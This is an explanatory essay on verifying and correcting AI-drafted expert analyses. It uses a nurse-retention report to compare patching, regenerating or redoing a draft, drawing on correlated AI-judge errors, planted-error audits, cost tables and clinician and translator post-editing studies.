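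*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a formula for how much information a panel of AI judges provides when its members share errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 when choosing the better of two answers, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

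The newest models did worse by this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. If all three approve a claim in the nurse analysis, the economist learns only a little more than from asking one.

Shared errors are not the only thing that matters, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p1 and p2 of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept a share of:

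p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

The table applies this formula to two equally good checkers, using correlations similar to those in these studies.

| Correlation between their errors | Each accepts 20% of false claims | Each accepts 10% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | Both accept 4.0% | Both accept 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 6.0% |

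Lowering the correlation between checkers from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a little, but halving each checker's error rate helps far more. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the internal signals of 15 open models for whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation by that amount, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly.

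The economist should therefore choose the most accurate reviewer available, and prefer one from another developer when two are about equally good. Having a person compare the draft with the official statistics is a different kind of check, because the statistics don't depend on any model's training.

### Letting software recalculate

Software that recalculates a number from the raw data isn't subject to fatigue or a model's tendencies, and it worked very well on the planted errors in the *PaperAnchor* experiment. A spreadsheet like the one described earlier takes time to set up but almost none to reuse. It is independent of the draft only if its data comes from the original source. If somebody copies the regional rates from the draft, the 8.4% figure will be copied too, and every sum will match the draft.

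Software can also look for contradictions when no data is available. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both has certainly made a mistake, and nobody needs to know the right answer to see it. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check misses its error. In different tests, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the cases where two models had both accepted a false claim. A contradiction is a good reason to look a claim up, but finding none is only weak evidence that the claim is right.

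### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

When a reviewer reports no errors, the draft may be clean or the reviewer may have missed its errors. To tell which, the economist can plant known errors in a copy of the analysis and count how many the colleague finds.

Suppose the economist plants 10 errors and keeps a list of them. The colleague finds 7 of them, along with 14 real errors. If the colleague catches real errors at the same 70% rate, the draft had about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real errors, and the colleague missed about 6. This works like capture-recapture, except that the planted errors replace the first reviewer's list.

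Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. Someone who finds 7 of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 35% to 93%, which would put the estimated total between 15 and 40 errors. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. In Song's tests, Claude in a new conversation found 48% of planted factual errors but only 19% of the places where something necessary was missing, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. The economist should therefore plant several kinds of error, including a misused study and a deleted caveat, and should not tell the colleague how many there are.

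Planting errors takes an hour or two, and there is a real danger that one of them reaches the minister. The safest approach is to make all corrections in the original file and throw the test copy away. The effort may not be worthwhile for a single report, but a ministry that produces many AI drafts could test its reviewers and its model prompts this way a few times a year.

### When is a partly independent check enough?

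Independent checks take more resources, mostly experts' time. If it takes ten minutes to look up a claim, checking 40 claims takes nearly seven hours, and a second blind reviewer doubles that. Answering the ministry's question without the draft could take days, and by then the colleague would have nearly redone the work from sources.

A more serious objection is that a colleague who never sees the draft may miss what it got right. For example, the draft might mention a change in pension rules that the colleague has never heard of. In Everett's trial, physicians working without the AI scored 75%, well below those who used it before or after making their own assessment. The check therefore only needs to stay independent until the colleague has recorded an answer. They should then read the draft for anything they missed. The radiologists in Fogliato's study seldom changed their answers at that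 stage, so it may help to ask the colleague for a written reason for rejecting any point that appears only in the draft.

For many claims, a partly independent check is enough. If the draft puts the East's vacancy rate at 7.0%, the colleague can read that figure first with little harm to the check, as long as they then open the official statistics and find the right region and month. The source gives a definite figure, and a careful person will notice if it differs from the draft's. The same is true of checking whether a study exists, or whether a quotation appears in it word for word.

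Seeing the draft first does more damage when the checker has to weigh evidence or notice a gap. A fluent draft can easily sway a reader on whether pay is the main reason nurses leave, whether the analysis left out shift patterns, or whether the recommendation follows from the findings. A report usually raises only a few such questions. The colleague could spend a morning answering them without the draft, then check the remaining claims with the draft and its sources side by side.

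## How should the choice be made in a given case?

The economist can compare the remedies by estimating how much expert time each would take and how much harm the remaining errors would do. Suppose checking a claim takes 10 minutes, fixing a wrong one takes another 20, and the 30 unchecked claims contain 9 errors, as in the simple estimate.

### What each remedy costs

In this table, times are in minutes and r is the share of claims that are wrong in a new draft.

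| Remedy | Production | Checking | Fixing | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch three claims and stop | 0 | 0 | 60 | 9 |
| Patch three claims and check the other 30 | 0 | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| Model revises with notes, economist checks | Writing the notes | 300, plus 10 for each earlier claim that changed | 240 | 0 |
| Regenerate and stop | Rewriting the request | 0 | 0 | 40r |
| Regenerate and check everything | Rewriting the request | 400 | 800r | 0 |
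| Redo from sources, second person checks | The writer's working time | 400 | 20 per error | 0 |

The last column assumes that checks catch every error. To add the harm from missed errors to the total, the economist can ask how much working time the ministry would give up to keep one wrong claim out of the final version, and multiply that by the number of errors left.

Asking the model to revise the draft saves little time here. Most of the 20 minutes a fix takes goes into finding the right answer, and the economist needs that answer to write the model a useful note.

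### When does regenerating take less time?

Keeping the draft takes 300 minutes to check the other 30 claims, 180 to fix the 9 errors expected among them and 60 to fix the 3 known errors, for a total of 540. Regenerating takes 400 minutes of checking plus 800r minutes of fixing, where r is the new draft's error rate. Regenerating is faster only if 400 + 800r is below 540, so r must be below 17.5%.

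Regenerating discards 100 minutes of completed checks, enough time for the economist to fix five claims. Since the old draft has about 12 errors, regenerating saves time only if the new one has fewer than 7 errors in 40 claims, an error rate below 17.5%.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- **The ten checked claims are typical.** With so few, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. At 7%, regenerating would not save time even if the new draft were perfect. At 65%, it would save time with any new error rate below 44%.
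- **The new draft also has 40 claims.** If it has 54 or more, checking them takes at least as long as keeping the old draft.
- **No earlier check carries over.** If 5 of the new claims match confirmed ones, the other 35 can have an error rate of up to 27%.
- **The new draft takes no expert time to produce.** *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the cost of AI work, counts setup, prompting, monitoring and waiting as part of an expert's time. If these take the economist half an hour, the limit falls from 17.5% to about 14%.
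- **Every check catches its error and every fix is right.** Both remedies then end with no errors, so harm doesn't affect the choice.

### How the answer changes

| Situation | Keep and check | Regenerate and check | Regenerate if the new error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims checked, 3 wrong | 540 | 400 + 800r | 17.5% |
| 20 claims checked, 6 wrong | 440 | 400 + 800r | 5% |
| 30 claims checked, 9 wrong | 340 | 400 + 800r | Never |
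| As in the first row, but a check takes 1 minute | 270 | 40 + 800r | About 29% |
| As in the first row, but checks catch two errors in three | 480, with 3 errors left | 400 + 533r, with about 13r errors left | 15–22.5%, depending on the harm |

Once the economist has checked 24 of the 40 claims, regenerating no longer saves time, however good the new draft is.

If software can do the checking, the economist loses little by discarding earlier checks. If the new checks are free and instant, the economist should choose whichever draft has fewer errors. Few claims can be checked this way, though, because software can confirm that a study exists more easily than it can confirm what the study found.

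Automated checks also cost money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested them on coding agents. Having the agent's own model check every step cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as running the agent without checks. Using a small local model as the checker still more than doubled the cost. Checking pays for itself only if it is infrequent or shortens the agent's work enough.

The last row of the table allows for errors that reviewers miss, as the physicians in Biro's experiment often did. A catch rate of two in three is realistic for some professional work. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators edited machine translations with planted critical errors and fixed 62.5% of the errors. When software highlighted suspect passages, they fixed about 90% but worked no faster. That was a best case, because the researchers had added highlights by hand for the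 errors the software missed.

With this catch rate, a patched draft still contains 3 of the 9 unknown errors. If missed errors did no harm, regenerating would be better at any new error rate below 15%. If harm were all that mattered, the limit would be 22.5%, the rate at which a new draft would also end up with 3 errors. Missed errors therefore only slightly change the choice between patching and regenerating. They matter more in deciding whether a second person should check the draft. Another check of the 30 claims would take 300 minutes and catch about 2 of the 3 remaining errors, which would take 40 minutes to fix. That is 170 minutes per error, so the check is worthwhile if keeping a wrong claim from reaching the minister is worth more than about three hours' work.

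### How much time do AI drafts save clinicians?

The 10 and 20 minutes are invented. Some of the best real measurements come from clinicians who edit AI-drafted replies to patients.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reports, from a study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations, that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies. In that study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete, but the study did not time anyone. It used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

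By this measure, the best drafts would reduce editing by 25–26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than AI errors. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses in the Dartmouth article that a draft may take longer to fix than to write afresh if 75% of its content needs changing, and that substantial benefits begin when less than 30% does. The study did not test these thresholds.

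NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 when they wrote from scratch. Time spent reviewing or ignoring other drafts often cancelled out that saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

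Other trials found no time savings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that drafts were associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford trial in which reading and writing times did not change, but clinicians reported a lower workload. So an expert's impression that patching a draft was quick is weak evidence that it was.

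A reply to a patient takes only a few minutes to write, so reading a draft can easily use up the time it saves. A draft can save much more time on an analysis that would take days to write.

### How do translators decide whether to edit or start again?

Translators who correct machine output (post-editing) often have software to help them choose. A quality-estimation model scores each translated sentence without comparing it to a correct translation. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes systems that accept sentences with good scores and send the others to a language model for editing. Some systems that pass hard requests to a stronger model have it start from scratch, while others have it refine the first answer.

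The Chinese translation platform YiCAT grades sentences A, B or C, where C means that the translator should edit heavily or translate again. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, found that 31 translation students took 0.95 seconds per word with the grades and 1.27 without. All the students worked without the grades first and with them a week later, so practice may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also note that translators have no widely accepted threshold for when to stop editing and translate from scratch.

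The right quality-score threshold for editing depends on the text and its purpose. In *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues, 2021), translators edited only sentences that scored below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, editing Dutch translations for publication took 33% of the usual time, and 95% of the sentences were acceptable, compared with 98% when translators edited everything. With the same threshold, editing Dutch translations of consumer complaints took 64% of the usual time, and the share of acceptable sentences fell from 98% to 84%. The tcworld industry article *A practical guide to machine translation quality prediction* describes setting thresholds separately for each model version, language and type of content.

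The scores can also be wrong. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), translators saw several versions of each passage, ranked by estimated quality, and often disagreed with the ranking. The economist should be at least as wary of a model's score for a policy analysis, which has no original text to check each sentence against.

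Post-editing usually saves time. In *DivEMT* (2022), eighteen professionals working in six languages were consistently faster at editing than at translating from scratch, but the gain varied widely between languages and translation systems. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (2023), Terribile found exceptions in a translation company's records. The amount of text translators changed was also a poor guide to their speed, which is a reason to be careful with Burdick's percentages.

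An editor has to read even the sentences that turn out to need no change. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected the grammar of 5,789 sentences. The editors took about 31 seconds per sentence on the originals and 27 on versions that software had already corrected. Deciding whether a sentence needed correction took a significant part of that time.

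### When is it quicker to do the work yourself?

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) worked out when it is worth trying a model before doing a task by hand. They used 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the attempt was not good enough, the expert did the whole task.

Let H be the time to do the task, R the time to review an attempt, M the time the model takes and w the chance that an attempt is good enough. One attempt followed, if necessary, by doing the task by hand takes an average of:

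M + R + (1 − w) × H

Trying a model first saves time on average only if its success rate, w, is greater than (M + R) / H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert takes to review its output, and H is the time the expert would take to do the task alone. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it had to succeed at least 28% of the time. It succeeded 39% of the time, which made experts 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and 1.39 times as fast with unlimited attempts. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so one attempt slowed experts down and repeated attempts more than doubled their time.

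Newer models succeed more often, but the formula still applies. It overstates the work needed after a failure, because experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar", many of which might have needed only a patch. It also leaves out harm, though experts rated about 3% of the losing attempts catastrophic.

Comparing R with H helps the economist decide which parts to redo from sources. A vacancy rate takes far less time to check than to estimate from scratch, so the draft's figure is worth checking even if the draft is unreliable. But suppose it takes five hours to work out why nurses leave, and four hours to check the draft's explanation properly. The explanation then has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth checking, so the economist should probably answer that question without using the draft.

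### Does cheap generation favour starting again?

An essay by a programmer, *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision*, argues that small patches are a habit from when understanding the surrounding code could take a day. An AI agent can now read all of it in minutes, so programmers can ask whether a faulty design caused the bug and, if so, replace the design.

In the essay's example, a tool that displayed the author's daily plans failed to show some draft messages because it looked for them under certain headings, while the model that wrote the plans put them wherever they fitted. The author changed the tool to search the whole document instead of applying the obvious patch, which was to add another heading to the list. The author then redesigned how the tool recognised headings, and the share it could classify rose from about 85% to 94.4%.

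The counterargument is that checking has not become easier as quickly as generating has. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power grows, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. *NOVA* (2026) shows formally that when checking requires far more resources than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can check.

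The nurse example supports the reply because it already treats the new draft as free, so cheaper generation would not change the 17.5% limit. In Patwardhan and colleagues' formula, even a perfect and instant model would make experts at most 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109) if they reviewed everything. Models could do some of the reviewing, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems have the same blind spots.

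The essay itself recommends a patch when reviewers lack the capacity for a redesign or when nobody can test the redesign properly. Its author could test each change by using the tool, but still had to fix two regressions that evening. The essay argues more convincingly that diagnosis now takes little enough effort to do before choosing a remedy.

### Which conditions favour each remedy?

| Condition | Patch | Regenerate | Redo from sources |
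|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the errors | Isolated slips, or one fault that a single correction fixes | A fault in the request or sources that the economist can correct | A fault that would also affect a new draft |
| Share already verified | More than about half | Little or none | Little, or checks that don't cover the main judgments |
| Framing | Sound | Wrong, but easy to state correctly | Wrong, and the right framing is itself uncertain |
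| Test | None needed beyond looking up the remaining claims | Quick and reliable | None, and checking takes nearly as long as doing the work |
| Stakes | Low, or high with a full check | Low, or high with a full check | High, especially for conclusions that rest on judgment |

The cause of the known errors matters because it affects how many errors are still to be found. If the three known errors were isolated and only 2% of the other claims are wrong, keeping the draft takes 300 + 12 + 60 = 372 minutes. A new draft would take 400 minutes to check even if it were perfect. If the errors arose because nobody gave the model the regional statistics, supplying them might reduce the new draft's error rate to 5%. Regenerating would then take 440 minutes instead of 540.

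Errors that share a cause can also be easy to patch. If every headcount wrongly includes midwives because one table does, the economist can correct the table and recalculate the rest.

When the framing is wrong, spending the 540 minutes would produce an accurate answer to the wrong question. In an example from the Dartmouth article, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the AI draft suggested changing her diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that correcting the dietary advice would not have raised.

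Whichever remedy is chosen, the amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error would do. With an error rate of 30%, checking a claim takes an average of 16 minutes, including fixes, and removes an average of 0.3 errors. That is worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than about 53 minutes of work. With a 5% error rate, the threshold rises to 220 minutes. The economist might therefore check only the main claims in a background note for colleagues, but every claim in an analysis that the minister will use to set nurses' pay.

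### Correcting the request before regenerating

If the economist runs the same request again with the same sources, the best guess for the new draft's error rate is still 30%. Regenerating then takes 400 + 240 = 640 minutes, 100 more than keeping the draft. A new draft could be better by luck, but the economist would have to check it to find out. Errors caused by the request or the sources are also likely to recur, as repeated runs of the same model have shown.

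Better instructions can improve a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their task descriptions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. In a separate test, a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its success rate by 5 percentage points. In the New York study, clinicians used 12% of the drafts before the hospital refined its prompts and 20% afterwards.

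For the nurse analysis, the economist would state that the ministry wants to know why nurses leave. They would define who counts as a nurse and attach the official statistics and exit surveys. They would also tell the model to cite only the supplied studies and to mark any claim it can't support.

The economist can then test the new draft by checking ten randomly chosen claims before committing to it. If at most one is wrong, they check the other 30. A draft with a 5% error rate would pass this test 91% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate would pass 15% of the time. If the new draft fails, the economist has lost 100 minutes plus the time spent on the request, but can go back to patching the old draft. They should therefore keep the old draft and the record of its checks until the new one passes.
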